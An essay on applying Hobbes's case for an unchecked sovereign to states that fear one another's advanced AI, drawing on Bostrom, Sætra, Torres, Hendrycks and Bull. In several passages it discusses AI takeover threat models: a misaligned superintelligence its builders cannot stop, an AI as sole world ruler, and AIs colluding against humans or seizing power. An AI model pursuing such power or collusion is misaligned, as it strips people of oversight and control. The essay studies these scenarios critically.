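# The Hobbesian case for a global sovereign applied to advanced AI

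## Hobbes's argument for an unchecked sovereign

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) argued that individuals should submit to a government because people with no common ruler have good reason to fear one another, and their fear makes them dangerous. The Hobbesian case for a global sovereign is that states should submit to a single world authority for the same reason. Hobbes compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other, but he never proposed a ruler over kings. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a reason to reconsider the idea, since states may come to fear one another's AI, as well as AI that nobody controls.

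Hobbes gave the argument its best-known form in *Leviathan* (1651), a book shaped by civil war. According to Garrath Williams's entry *Thomas Hobbes* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hobbes left England for his own safety in 1640 and stayed in France until 1651, while the wars at home led to the king's execution and a republic. Hobbes concluded that people need a sovereign, a person or body whose commands are final and enforced within a territory. He also thought the sovereign must be unchecked, so that no court, assembly or rival power could lawfully judge, divide or remove it.

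### Equality and the causes of quarrel

Hobbes begins with the state of nature, the condition of people with no common power over them, which he describes in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*. He first claims that people in this condition are roughly equal. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or by teaming up with others who face the same danger. People are also roughly equal in practical wisdom, he argues, because it comes from experience, which everyone gains equally in equal time. He adds, with some irony, that people's satisfaction with their own share of wisdom is the best sign that it is evenly distributed.

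This natural equality means that nobody is safe through strength alone and that nobody is so superior that the rest would obey. Both points would fail if someone were out of everyone else's reach.

Hobbes argues that equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want, and that when two people want a thing they cannot share, they become enemies. He calls this cause of quarrel competition. People also fight to be safe, out of diffidence, an old word for distrust. The third cause is glory, or reputation, which people sometimes fight for over a smile or a difference of opinion.

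Hobbes's argument depends mainly on diffidence, meaning distrust of others. Someone who plants a field has to expect that others will join forces to take the crop, and perhaps the farmer's life as well. Hobbes argues that waiting for them is a poor defense, and that the reasonable course is to move first and master as many people as possible, until nobody left is strong enough to be a threat. The argument requires only that some people enjoy conquest for its own sake, because then those who would gladly live within modest bounds can't survive for long on defense alone. Williams stresses this point against readers who think the problem would go away if Hobbes had a kinder view of human nature.

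Hobbes calls the result a war of everyone against everyone, but he uses "war" in a special sense. He compares it to foul weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. War, likewise, is the whole period in which people know that others are willing to fight and have no assurance to the contrary, so it can include nights on which nobody attacks. Much of the damage comes from this constant readiness to fight, since few people will farm, build or trade if they expect to lose the proceeds. Hobbes describes life in this condition as "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short."

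As evidence, Hobbes pointed to peoples in America, whom he wrongly thought had hardly any government, and to what happens in a civil war. He also asked readers to consider that they lock their doors at night and their chests by day, even with laws and armed officers to protect them.

### Two neighbors who arm

An example with invented numbers shows how fear alone can produce this result. Ruth and Owen farm adjoining land, with no police or court nearby. Each can buy weapons or go without, and neither wants to attack the other. If both stay unarmed, they live well and each gets a value of 4. If both arm, each bears the expense and worry and gets 2. If only one arms, that person is safe but has wasted money and gets 3, while the other is at the armed neighbor's mercy and gets 0.

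| | Owen stays unarmed | Owen arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth stays unarmed** | Ruth 4, Owen 4 | Ruth 0, Owen 3 |
| **Ruth arms** | Ruth 3, Owen 0 | Ruth 2, Owen 2 |

If Ruth were certain that Owen would stay unarmed, she would stay unarmed too, because 4 is more than 3. But she isn't certain. If he arms with probability *p*, staying unarmed is worth 4(1 − *p*) to her on average, and arming is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Arming is therefore the better choice when *p* is greater than one third.

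So a suspicion well short of even odds is enough. Ruth can have that suspicion without thinking badly of Owen, if she thinks he might be unsure about her. Owen reasons the same way, and seeing her carry a gun home settles his doubts. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. A lecturer at Pomona College, in course notes on Hobbes, describes the same trap, in which people without power are vulnerable, people who gather power threaten others, and expecting a first strike makes one more likely.

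Game theorists call this situation an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it trusts the other to show restraint too. If the 3 in the table were a 5, because an armed neighbor could profit by robbing an unarmed one, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would then do better by defecting whatever the other did, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Scholars still disagree about which interpretation fits Hobbes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, S. A. Lloyd and Susanne Sreedhar list the prisoner's dilemma as one reading among several. On other readings, conflict comes from shortsightedness, or from passions such as pride and envy that overrule calmer judgment. The remedy depends on the interpretation, since better information about Owen might be all Ruth needs in an assurance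 game but would not help her in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Why promises are not enough

Why don't Ruth and Owen just promise each other to stay unarmed? Hobbes's answer starts in chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, with the right of nature, which is each person's liberty to use their own power, as they see fit, to stay alive. Since each person also judges what staying alive requires, the right extends in practice to everything, including other people's bodies. In Williams's example, a man stretches his arms, and his neighbor mistakes this for raising a musket and shoots him. Nobody has the authority to rule that the neighbor judged wrongly. People in this position may have many moral ideas and be sure that they are in the right, but they have no shared judge, and Hobbes concludes that where there is no common power, nothing is unjust.

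Alongside this right, Hobbes sets out laws of nature, which are rules for self-preservation that people can work out by reason. The first is to seek peace as far as there is hope of it, and otherwise to use every advantage of war. The second is to be willing to give up the right to everything, keeping only as much liberty against others as one would allow them. This second law applies only "when others are so too," since a person who disarms alone becomes prey, and no law of nature requires that. The third is to keep agreements.

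The difficulty is with agreements that take time to carry out, which Hobbes calls covenants. Suppose Ruth hands over her gun today and Owen promises to hand over his tomorrow. Ruth has no assurance that he will, and by going first, Hobbes writes, she "does but betray" herself to her enemy. In the state of nature, any reasonable suspicion makes such a covenant void, provided it rests on something new, since a danger Ruth already knew about did not stop her from promising. Hobbes could think of only two motives that make people keep their word, fear of what follows if they break it and pride in not needing to break it, and he thought pride too rare to rely on. He writes in chapter 17 that "covenants, without the sword, are but words," because without a common power nobody inspires enough fear to make people keep them.

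Hobbes then considers some less drastic remedies. A small band of allies gives no security, because a few extra fighters on the other side can decide the outcome, and that invites an attack. How large a group must be depends on the enemy it fears. A large crowd isn't secure either if everyone in it follows their own judgment, since they get in each other's way and a few people who agree can defeat them. An alliance for a single war falls apart once the enemy is gone. Bees and ants live together without a government, but they don't compete for honor, and none of them thinks it could govern the group better. Hobbes argues that if a great multitude of people could keep the peace with no power over them, then all of humanity could, and nobody would need a government.

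### A contract that leaves the sovereign out

Hobbes proposes that people hand all their power to one person or one assembly. Each person agrees with every other to transfer the right to govern themselves to this ruler and to accept its acts as their own, provided that the other does the same. The majority picks the ruler. Anyone who voted against the choice must go along with it or remain in the state of war, where others may kill them without injustice.

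Subjects make promises only to one another, and the sovereign promises nothing. In chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, Hobbes argues that the sovereign could not have made a binding contract with its subjects. It could not have contracted with the people as a whole, because before there is a sovereign they are only a crowd and cannot act as one party. Separate contracts with each individual would be void as soon as the sovereign took power, since each subject would already have authorized any act they complained of. And if some subjects accused the sovereign of breaking its terms while others denied it, there would be no judge above them all to decide, so they would be back to settling the matter by force.

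It follows that the sovereign cannot break the contract, so subjects can never claim release from it by accusing him of a breach. Hobbes admits that a sovereign can act wickedly. His example is the biblical King David, who had his subject Uriah killed. Hobbes argues that David wronged God but did Uriah no injury, because Uriah had given him the right to do as he pleased.

Suppose such a ruler imposes a penalty worth 3 on Ruth or Owen for arming. Arming is then worth 0 to Ruth if Owen is unarmed and −1 if he is armed, while staying unarmed is worth 4 and 0, so she does better without weapons whatever he does. More importantly, the same is true of Owen, so she no longer has a reason to fear him, and either of them can safely be the first to keep a promise.

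Whoever has the task of keeping the peace, Hobbes argues, has a right to the means, and the sovereign alone decides which means are necessary. Its main rights are:

- to make the laws, including the rules about who owns what
- to judge every dispute
- to decide on war and peace, command the army and raise taxes to pay for it
- to choose ministers, judges and officers
- to reward, punish and grant honors
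- to decide which opinions people may teach, and who examines books before publication

Subjects may not replace the sovereign, punish it or accuse it of injustice. Hobbes thought that the sovereign's rights must not be divided, and that even the worst use of them is a lesser evil than civil war. He preferred monarchy on practical grounds, but an assembly could hold the same powers and be just as unchecked.

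Williams points out that if the state of nature is nearly as bad as Hobbes says, people in it could never make such an agreement or carry it out, because the founding contract is itself a covenant and no sovereign yet exists to enforce it. Hobbes came close to conceding this at the end of *Leviathan*, where he wrote that hardly any state has a beginning that one could justify in good conscience. Williams takes him to mean that people should behave *as if* they had made the contract. That may explain why the subjects of an existing government should obey it, but not how people without a government would get one.

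### Rule by agreement and rule by force

Hobbes's second route to sovereignty, acquisition, doesn't depend on strangers trusting each other. Sovereignty by acquisition is rule gained by force and accepted by the defeated out of fear, whereas sovereignty by institution is rule created by an agreement among those who will be ruled. In chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, he says the only difference is whom people fear. Those who institute a sovereign do so out of fear of one another, while the conquered submit to the person they fear. The sovereign's rights are the same in both cases.

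The victor gains those rights only when the defeated promise obedience in return for their lives and bodily liberty. A captive in chains has made no such promise, owes nothing, and may escape or even kill the captor without injustice.

The obvious objection is that a promise made at sword-point isn't binding. Hobbes replies that people who throw their goods into the sea to save a sinking ship do so willingly, even though they act from fear. He adds that if fear made covenants void, no government could bind anyone, since people also institute a sovereign out of fear. This reply is consistent, but Hobbes overlooks that a conqueror, unlike a storm, threatens people to get something from them. Williams thinks Hobbes has no good explanation for why a promise should bind someone who made it to the person threatening them.

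### When obedience ends

The sovereign has no duties under the contract, but Hobbes says in chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, that the subjects' obligation lasts only as long as the sovereign has the power to protect them. People submitted to be safe, and they can't give up by contract the right to protect themselves when nobody else will. If a monarch loses a war and submits to the victor, his subjects owe obedience to the victor too. If the enemy only holds him prisoner, they still owe obedience to him and to the officials he appointed.

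Hobbes leaves subjects some liberties even under a sovereign in full control. They may resist anyone who comes to kill them, even the sovereign's officers carrying out a just sentence. They may refuse to kill or injure themselves on command, or to confess to a crime without a pardon. A conscript may often decline to fight if he sends an able substitute, but not when the country's defense needs everyone who can carry a weapon. Nobody may resist the sovereign on behalf of another person, guilty or innocent, because a government that had to allow this could not protect anyone.

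These exceptions have troubled readers from the start. Hobbes's contemporary Bishop Bramhall called *Leviathan* a rebel's catechism. Lloyd and Sreedhar explain the worry that if each subject decides whether the protection is still good enough, people may never really have left the state of nature. Williams makes the related criticism that the duty to obey lapses just when a failing government most needs support. Both criticisms seem fair. They also show how much the argument depends on actual power, since for Hobbes a ruler who cannot protect anyone has no claim to obedience, even with a perfect title.

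### Four terms from the study of AI

Applying this argument to AI requires some modern terms. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than humans at nearly every cognitive task. An *intelligence explosion* is very fast AI progress that results when each AI system helps build a better one. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let a state, company or AI system dominate the world. *Alignment* is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. A misaligned system pursues other goals, and if it is capable enough, the people who built it may be unable to stop it.

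## The argument extended to states facing advanced AI

States have no common power over them, so they stand toward one another somewhat as Ruth and Owen did. Scholars of international relations use the term *domestic analogy* for reasoning about states as if they stood to one another as individuals do without government. If advanced AI is what states fear, the analogy leads to an argument with five premises:

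1. Advanced AI leaves states as exposed to destruction as individuals are without a government.
2. Agreements among states fail unless someone can enforce them.
3. States could set up a world sovereign, or a conqueror could.
4. Life under that sovereign would be less bad than continued rivalry.
5. Only an unchecked sovereign would work.

The conclusion is that states should submit to a single, unchecked world authority.

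Each premise has a counterpart in Hobbes's case for a ruler over individuals. The main change is that states' exposure to AI replaces individuals' natural equality. A rival could use AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and a misaligned system could harm every state, including the one that built it.

### What follows if a premise is false

If states are less vulnerable than the argument requires, they could live with their fear of one another, as Hobbes thought kings could. A world government might still be useful for some purposes, but no state would have a reason to give up all its sovereignty to it.

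If agreements can hold without an enforcer, states can become safer while giving up less than they would to a global sovereign. For instance, they could sign a treaty that limits dangerous AI projects and lets inspectors check compliance. Such a treaty is more likely to hold if states are in an assurance game, where each would cooperate if it trusted the others to do the same, than if they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

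If nobody could set up a world sovereign, the argument describes a safer world but gives no way to reach it. Trying and failing might also be worse than not trying, since a state that sets out to rule the others gives them a reason to strike first. The premise that states can't trust one another to keep a treaty on AI is in tension with the premise that they could set up a sovereign, because they would have to trust one another while they handed over their weapons. Williams raised the same difficulty about Hobbes's founding contract, and conquest avoids it only by removing the need for prior consent.

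States should refuse a global sovereign if life under it would be worse than rivalry, even if it were easy to set up and certain to end the rivalry. One advantage of a sovereign is that people can more easily avoid force when it comes from a single known source. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* makes this point about ordinary states, where even people under unjust laws are better off if they can learn the rules and so escape violence. But that benefit depends on the ruler following the rules, and nobody can make an unchecked ruler do so.

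Finally, a world government might work even if courts, elections or member states with powers of their own could restrain it. In that case there would still be an argument for world government, but it would no longer be Hobbes's. Dropping the premise that the sovereign must be unchecked also makes it easier to argue that world government is better than rivalry between states, because the fewer checks a sovereign faces, the harder it is to believe that life under it would be tolerable.

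The conclusion requires all five premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole set about 33%. Dropping the premise that the sovereign must be unchecked raises this to 41%. These numbers are invented, but an argument like this can seem convincing at every step and still be more likely to fail than succeed.

### Inventions that rivals cannot safely hold

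The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the most detailed support for the premises about exposure and agreements. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial), and some gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls through luck. A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew that in advance. If a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough, any science student could have destroyed a city.

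Nick Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, especially when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

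Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. He sets the threshold below extinction because he thinks people who value living in a sovereign state could reasonably prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, with a nickname for each:

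- **Easy nukes:** mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people with the motive are enough to cause it.
- **Safe first strike:** powerful actors, usually states, can cause devastation and have an incentive to do so.
- **Worse global warming:** a great many people each gain from doing a little damage, and the total is devastating.
- **Surprising strangelets:** a technology carries a hidden danger, so that even a well-coordinated world would use it and be destroyed by accident.

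Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario is the closest to Hobbes's argument. He imagines a Cold War in which each superpower could find the other's missile submarines and neither could detect a launch. Whoever struck first would survive relatively unscathed and the other would be destroyed, so fear alone could start the war. He lists AI among the technologies that might create this situation, along with biological weapons, swarms of killer drones and atomic-scale manufacturing.

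Bostrom also imagines that the scientists building the first atomic bomb had calculated a 1% chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would not wait. Bostrom counts this as the same kind of vulnerability as the safe first strike, because rivalry gives each side a reason to risk everyone's lives. A government faces a similar choice if it thinks superintelligence might be misaligned and beyond anyone's control, but expects a rival to build it anyway.

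Bostrom argues that effective global governance would make the problem of a safe first strike trivial to solve, because the world authority would forbid every state to use the technology destructively and send inspectors. He finds it plausible that states would fail to coordinate without such governance, and his main evidence is nuclear disarmament. Both superpowers accepted that the danger was real, and getting rid of most of their nuclear weapons would have saved them trillions of dollars, but decades of effort achieved only limited cuts.

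This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the superpowers failed to disarm but still avoided nuclear war without a common ruler. Bostrom would reply that a black ball could leave less room for error, and that the world might have little time to react. Negotiating a treaty and building the institutions to enforce it can take decades, while protection could be needed very soon after a danger becomes clear. An intelligence explosion would make this worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the world would have to respond far faster than human institutions are designed to. But a world government run by people is also a human institution. The need for speed is therefore a reason to set one up before the danger appears, or to hand the task to an AI, but a poor reason to expect that people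 could do it during a crisis.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In his view, the hypothesis supports global governance and surveillance roughly in proportion to its probability. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of either and does not conclude whether either would be desirable overall. The authority he has in mind would need power only over the most dangerous matters, such as great-power war and weapons of mass destruction.

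### Counting people instead of states

An obvious objection to the domestic analogy is that a state is not a person. Sætra (2022), in *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government*, sets out two ways to extend Hobbes's reasoning, and only the first requires states to resemble people. On that approach, if states are similar enough to individuals, it is rational for them to form a world government by covenant or, failing that, to accept one by conquest. Sætra prefers the second, which starts from the claim that individuals matter and states have no value of their own.

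Hobbes valued peace because it lets individuals escape violent death. On Sætra's reading, he defended states only because they kept order in his time. By that reasoning, a system of states and a world government should both be judged by how well they secure peace for individuals. Hobbes's rule that people owe obedience to whoever protects them supports this reading. Sætra also quotes the international relations scholar Hedley Bull, who observed that Hobbes offers no reason to prefer one's own sovereign to a foreign one.

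Sætra also argues that the existence of states does not prove that people have left the state of nature. Hobbes's state of nature already contained families, alliances and other groups, which were useful but unreliable. Today's states may be larger versions of these groups, in which case the present order is a late stage of the state of nature.

He applies the argument to two problems of 2022, not to AI. One is Russia's invasion of Ukraine, where governments that arguably had the power to intervene militarily chose not to. The other is the environmental crisis, especially climate change, where states have the means to act but have failed to use them adequately. Both cases show states failing to protect people, but they do not show that a world government would do better. To stop the invasion, such a government would have needed enough force to defeat a nuclear power.

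Applied to AI, Sætra's approach makes the premise about exposure easier to defend. A state can survive an attack with its borders and government intact while millions of its people die. On this approach, the premise holds if rivalry over AI endangers people, whether or not their states survive. But the approach also raises the standard for the sovereign, because a world government that kept the peace by persecuting a minority would fail some of the individuals it was created to protect.

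Sætra leaves open whether a world state might be too large to be stable, as Immanuel Kant thought, and whether the transition might kill so many people that nobody should attempt it. He also doesn't say what form the government should take, although he notes that Hobbes's theory allows undemocratic ones. He concludes that people should look for workable paths to a world government, prepare for them, and take one if it becomes available.

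### Three candidates for the sovereign

All the candidates would create a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. So could a moral code shared by everyone, if people enforced it on one another and it led them to act together.

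A singleton can have internal checks on its power. In a democratic world republic, for example, voters could remove the leaders and courts could overrule them, even though the republic would have no rival. According to Bostrom, all singletons would be able to solve global coordination problems such as arms races. He thinks one will more likely than not eventually form, partly because people have organized themselves in ever larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies. He is forecasting a singleton rather than recommending one, and he warns that if it goes bad, the whole civilization will too.

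**A world state made by treaty** would be sovereignty by institution. States would agree to transfer their power over AI, and perhaps their armies, to a common authority. They could bargain over its terms and build in checks. Bostrom suggests that a singleton created before anyone gains a decisive lead could share the benefits more fairly. Trust is a bigger problem for this candidate than for the others, because each state would have to give up power before it could be sure the others would.

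**A winning state or coalition** would rule by acquisition. In the *Vulnerable World* paper, Bostrom notes that one superpower could in theory satisfy his argument if it became dominant enough to impose protective measures on everyone else in an emergency. AI might provide that dominance, since an actor with a large enough lead could stop others from catching up. Some forecasters expect that whichever project first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, will in effect become a world government. No state would need to trust its rivals, but an attempt to take control by force could start the war that the sovereign is supposed to prevent.

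The sovereign could itself be an AI. Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, argues by elimination for a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence. Technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses are giving individuals and small groups unprecedented power to attack. Some scholars have proposed that states respond by becoming a little less liberal and adopting mass surveillance. Bostrom sketches an extreme version, in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for suspicious behavior. He calculates that monitoring everyone at $140 per person per year would cost less than 1% of annual world output.

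Torres objects that the spread of these technologies also undermines states' capacity to enforce the law. States would then be losing power just when they needed more of it to carry out mass surveillance. For now, the only solution Torres finds plausible is a superintelligence that rules under a "post-singularity social contract," an agreement for the world that follows runaway AI progress. Torres takes this as a new reason to prioritize the control problem, the problem of making sure that AI beyond the human level improves human well-being.

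If Torres is right about the weakness of states, Hobbes's theory would imply that they are losing their claim to obedience. But an argument by elimination has to consider every alternative, and narrower measures might provide some protection. Bostrom mentions background checks for people who work in certain biology labs, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling the machines that make it. These measures would not cover every danger, but they could help gain time.

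Hobbes avoided the question of how to hold a sovereign to its promises by leaving the sovereign out of the social contract. If a superintelligent sovereign made promises to its subjects, they could not enforce them and would have to rely on its builders having aligned it properly. A misaligned superintelligence would be one of the dangers that led people to seek a sovereign. Other writers imagine a more limited "night-watchman" superintelligence, which would prevent catastrophes and otherwise leave people alone.

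The phrase "AI Leviathan" can be confusing because people use it and similar phrases for several different arrangements. The blog essay *lev ai athan* considers whether an AGI might play the role of Hobbes's sovereign by keeping humanity from destroying itself. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* warns of a government that acquires a superintelligent brain, arguing that governments make their own laws and that even the best have resorted to torture when they felt threatened.

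Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses "Leviathan" to mean a group of AIs that police one another. He expects competition to favor selfish AIs, and he proposes that cooperative ones band together, with human help, to restrain any that try to seize power. This Leviathan is therefore meant to prevent a single AI from ruling the world. He models it on what the anthropologist Christopher Boehm called a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which ordinary members of a group combine against a would-be tyrant. Hendrycks warns that the AIs might collude against humans, and that the arrangement would be useless if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, so it depends on something like natural equality among AIs.

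### Who defends the whole argument

None of these authors defends all five premises as a case about states that fear one another's AI. Torres comes closest, since a superintelligence with no rival would be very hard to check. But Torres starts from the dangers posed by individuals and small groups, and a social contract could give the AI duties that Hobbes's sovereign never had. Bostrom's support for the premises about exposure and agreements depends on his hypothesis being true, and he does not argue that a world authority must be unchecked. Sætra defends the general Hobbesian case for world government but does not apply it to AI or settle how such a government could arise and what powers it should have. Hendrycks proposes that AIs restrain one another, which is not a defense of a global sovereign.

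The closest historical precedent concerns nuclear weapons. In 1947, the political theorist James Burnham argued that these weapons would lead either to the destruction of civilization or to a world empire with a monopoly on them (Jebari and Adler, *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, 2025). The philosopher Gregory Kavka later examined the Hobbesian case for world government in the nuclear age.

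Jebari and Adler argue that a world system of governance would reduce the risk of human extinction, including from AI. It would make war between great powers less likely, ease the competition that leads them to neglect safety, and help them agree on rules that distrust now prevents. Such a system could be anything from a voluntary union of sovereign states to a centralized world state with a monopoly on force, and they consider these quite similar in their effect on extinction risk. This is a strong claim, because a voluntary union may be unable to keep a member that wants to leave. If it is correct, though, states could get most of the protection without an unchecked sovereign, and Hobbes's last premise would be false.

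## Whether states are as vulnerable as individuals

Hobbes saw that rulers are in the same position toward one another as people without a government, but he did not conclude that they need a ruler of their own. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, he cites kings and other sovereigns as evidence that people with no common power over them would be at war. Sovereigns, he writes, are always "in the state and posture of gladiators," with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in their neighbors' countries. But he adds that because they uphold "the industry of their subjects" in this way, this posture does not cause the misery that individuals suffer without a government.

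A ruler can relieve much of that misery without ending the danger from abroad. If Ruth and Owen live in the same kingdom and a hostile one lies across the river, both can still plant their fields, because the law protects each from the other. *Hobbes and the International Anarchy* (Bull, 1981) observes that the sovereigns who create anarchy abroad also make social life possible at home, and that Hobbes perhaps thought this benefit justified the anarchy. Bull imagines that all states agree to disarm completely. Each would still want enough armed forces to keep order at home, and those forces would again matter in its relations with other states. Few people would choose to live without any such forces to escape the danger from abroad.

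Lloyd (2013), in *Hobbes Today*, gives two more reasons for Hobbes's lack of concern about foreign war. Hobbes thought of it as something a small part of the population did on distant battlefields, whereas a civil war ruins crops, catches civilians in the crossfire and forces everyone to choose a side. He also expected foreign wars to be rare, since he defined a commonwealth as a union large enough to make an enemy hesitate to attack. If a foreign army did conquer the country, its people could transfer their obedience to the victor and be protected again.

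Hobbes may even have expected good government at home to prevent some wars without a world sovereign. The legal scholar David Singh Grewal attributes to him the view that a state able to keep the peace within its borders is unlikely to wage aggressive war beyond them. Hobbes also approved of leagues between states, calling them lawful and "profitable for the time they last," as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) notes.

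A century later, Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued almost the opposite. He wrote that people had taken every precaution against private wars, only to start national wars "a thousand times more terrible." The twentieth century fits Rousseau's description better than Hobbes's. Lloyd lists universal drafts, the firebombing of cities, atomic bombs and blockades, and grants that Hobbes's reasoning may now look naive. But she points out that Hobbes claimed only that anarchy among states does less damage than anarchy among individuals, which she thinks might well be true. Even if it is, people can have good reason to leave anarchy among states.

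### How a state differs from a person

Hobbes's natural equality depends on how easily people die, and Bull collects several reasons why states are harder to destroy. The philosopher Baruch Spinoza pointed out that a person sleeps every day, often gets sick and finally grows old, while a state can set up defenses that do not depend on any one member. The military theorist Carl von Clausewitz argued that war is a series of blows with time between them to reconsider, never a single instantaneous blow, and that even a defeated state may recover.

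Bull also argues that some states are more exposed than others. Great powers are safer than small ones, and islands have at times been safer than countries with land borders. Between the world wars, Canada had a reputation as a "fireproof house," while Belgium and Holland were in the front line. Hobbes's individuals submit to a sovereign partly because none of them is strong enough to be safe alone. But a state much stronger than its neighbors might reasonably expect to do better on its own than under a common ruler, and weaker states might seek its protection instead of a world government's.

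States also need one another less than individuals do. A person living alone can hardly farm, keep watch and raise children at the same time, but a state has different people for each task and can often feed itself. Individuals also form a commonwealth partly to defend themselves against outsiders, but humanity has no outsiders to fear. Bull calls this a classic obstacle to humanity's political unity. Lloyd can imagine all the world's peoples uniting against invaders from space, but only until the invaders were defeated. An AI that nobody controls might be a similar common threat.

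States also differ from individuals in that a government that submits to a sovereign makes that decision for its subjects. In a chapter of *Hobbes Today*, the philosopher Chris Naticchia argues that Hobbes's rulers receive their authority for the sake of their subjects' peace, defense and comfort, and would exceed it by knowingly sacrificing these for an international cause. On this reading, a government may submit to a world authority only if it believes its own people will be better off. The Hobbesian case implies that they will be, but a government that merely suspects so would be risking other people's safety.

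According to Bull, the most radical criticism of the domestic analogy comes from the tradition of the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius. Grotians hold that states already form a society, with laws, trade and diplomacy but no government. They think this society is closer to John Locke's state of nature than to Hobbes's, because in Locke's people recognize common rules but enforce them crudely and unevenly. Bull thinks this describes much of world politics, but that states still come into conflict over gain, glory and security, as Hobbes said, and that this becomes obvious in a crisis.

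### Beitz's four differences and Sætra's replies

In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), Charles Beitz argued that states differ from Hobbes's individuals in four ways. Sætra answers each point while defending a Hobbesian world government.

| Difference, according to Beitz | Sætra's reply |
|---|---|
| Individuals in the state of nature are isolated, while states form coalitions. | Hobbes's state of nature includes families, alliances and larger groups. |
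| Individuals are roughly equal in power, while some states are too strong to be vulnerable in the same way. | Nuclear weapons, globalization and digital technology have made states more vulnerable, and their leaders always were. |
| Individuals are completely independent of one another, while states are not. | People in Hobbes's state of nature have ties to one another too. |
| Individuals have no means of enforcing contracts, while states have some. | Hobbes says that some covenants are binding even without a sovereign. |

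Sætra is right about coalitions. Hobbes says that the weak can kill the strong by joining with others, and in *De Cive*, an earlier book, he calls a family "a little city." The philosopher David Gauthier, in *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969), tried to reconcile these families with a war of everyone against everyone by treating the state of nature as a logical abstraction whose inhabitants had never had families. On that reading, Beitz's point would hold. But Sætra objects that Hobbes claims to describe real human nature, which readers can check by examining themselves, and that it would be odd for him to rely on imaginary people at the crucial step of his argument.

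This reply puts more society in the state of nature, which must make it less miserable. Sætra accepts that Hobbes's famous description may be exaggerated. He cites the scholar Kinch Hoekstra, who traces its list of missing things, such as arts, letters and navigation, to a convention of describing "uncivilized" peoples by what they lacked. So Sætra narrows the gap between individuals and states partly by making life without a government look better, which also gives people less reason to accept an unchecked sovereign, whether over a country or the world. Sætra would say that the prospect of a short and violent life is reason enough to accept one.

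His reply on independence is less convincing. Families and bands show that people depend on members of their own group, whereas states also depend on rivals they trade with. Trade gives both sides a reason to avoid war, but it also exposes them to embargoes, and a country that relies on imported food is no longer protected by self-sufficiency.

On contracts, Sætra points to Hobbes's example of a captive who promises a ransom and is bound to pay it. Hobbes also thought that fear of a spiritual power could make people keep their word. But these ways of binding people are much weaker than the sanctions and inspections available to states, and Sætra says only that he has partly dismissed Beitz's point. He has little to gain by pressing his reply, since a world where agreements hold without a sovereign has less need for one.

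The dispute about vulnerability matters most. Sætra's best evidence is that nuclear weapons can destroy an entire state suddenly. His other examples are weaker. Foreign powers can use social media to undermine a government, but states usually survive that. He also cites Immanuel Kant's insistence that states at war must not use assassins or poisoners, which suggests that rulers had reason to fear for their lives long before nuclear weapons. But, as Spinoza pointed out, a state that loses its ruler can find another. Sætra could reply that only individuals matter, and that those who make a state's decisions can always die. That is true, but someone in a powerful state with a working police force is still much safer than Ruth was with no police.

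### The nuclear argument for world government

Nuclear weapons were the first serious reason to think that states had become as easy to kill as people. Bull asks whether a nuclear war could be the single blow that Clausewitz thought impossible, one that a state could not recover from because it might destroy the whole people too. He also asks whether the spread of these weapons would make states equal, since a small country with enough warheads could destroy a large one.

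Some of the best-known skeptics about international cooperation changed their minds for this reason. According to Campbell Craig's *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), the realists Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau had concluded by around 1960 that nuclear weapons made a world state logically necessary, though they did not think it would be easy to create one. Niebuhr worried that a world government without a strong sense of community among its people would have to rule by authoritarian methods.

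The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued in the 1990s that destructive technology had made states as vulnerable as individuals in Hobbes's state of nature. The international relations scholar Alexander Wendt used this argument in 2003 under the name "nuclear one-worldism." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that as weapons become more destructive, it becomes more "functional" for states to accept a common authority, just as the dangers of living without one made it functional for individuals.

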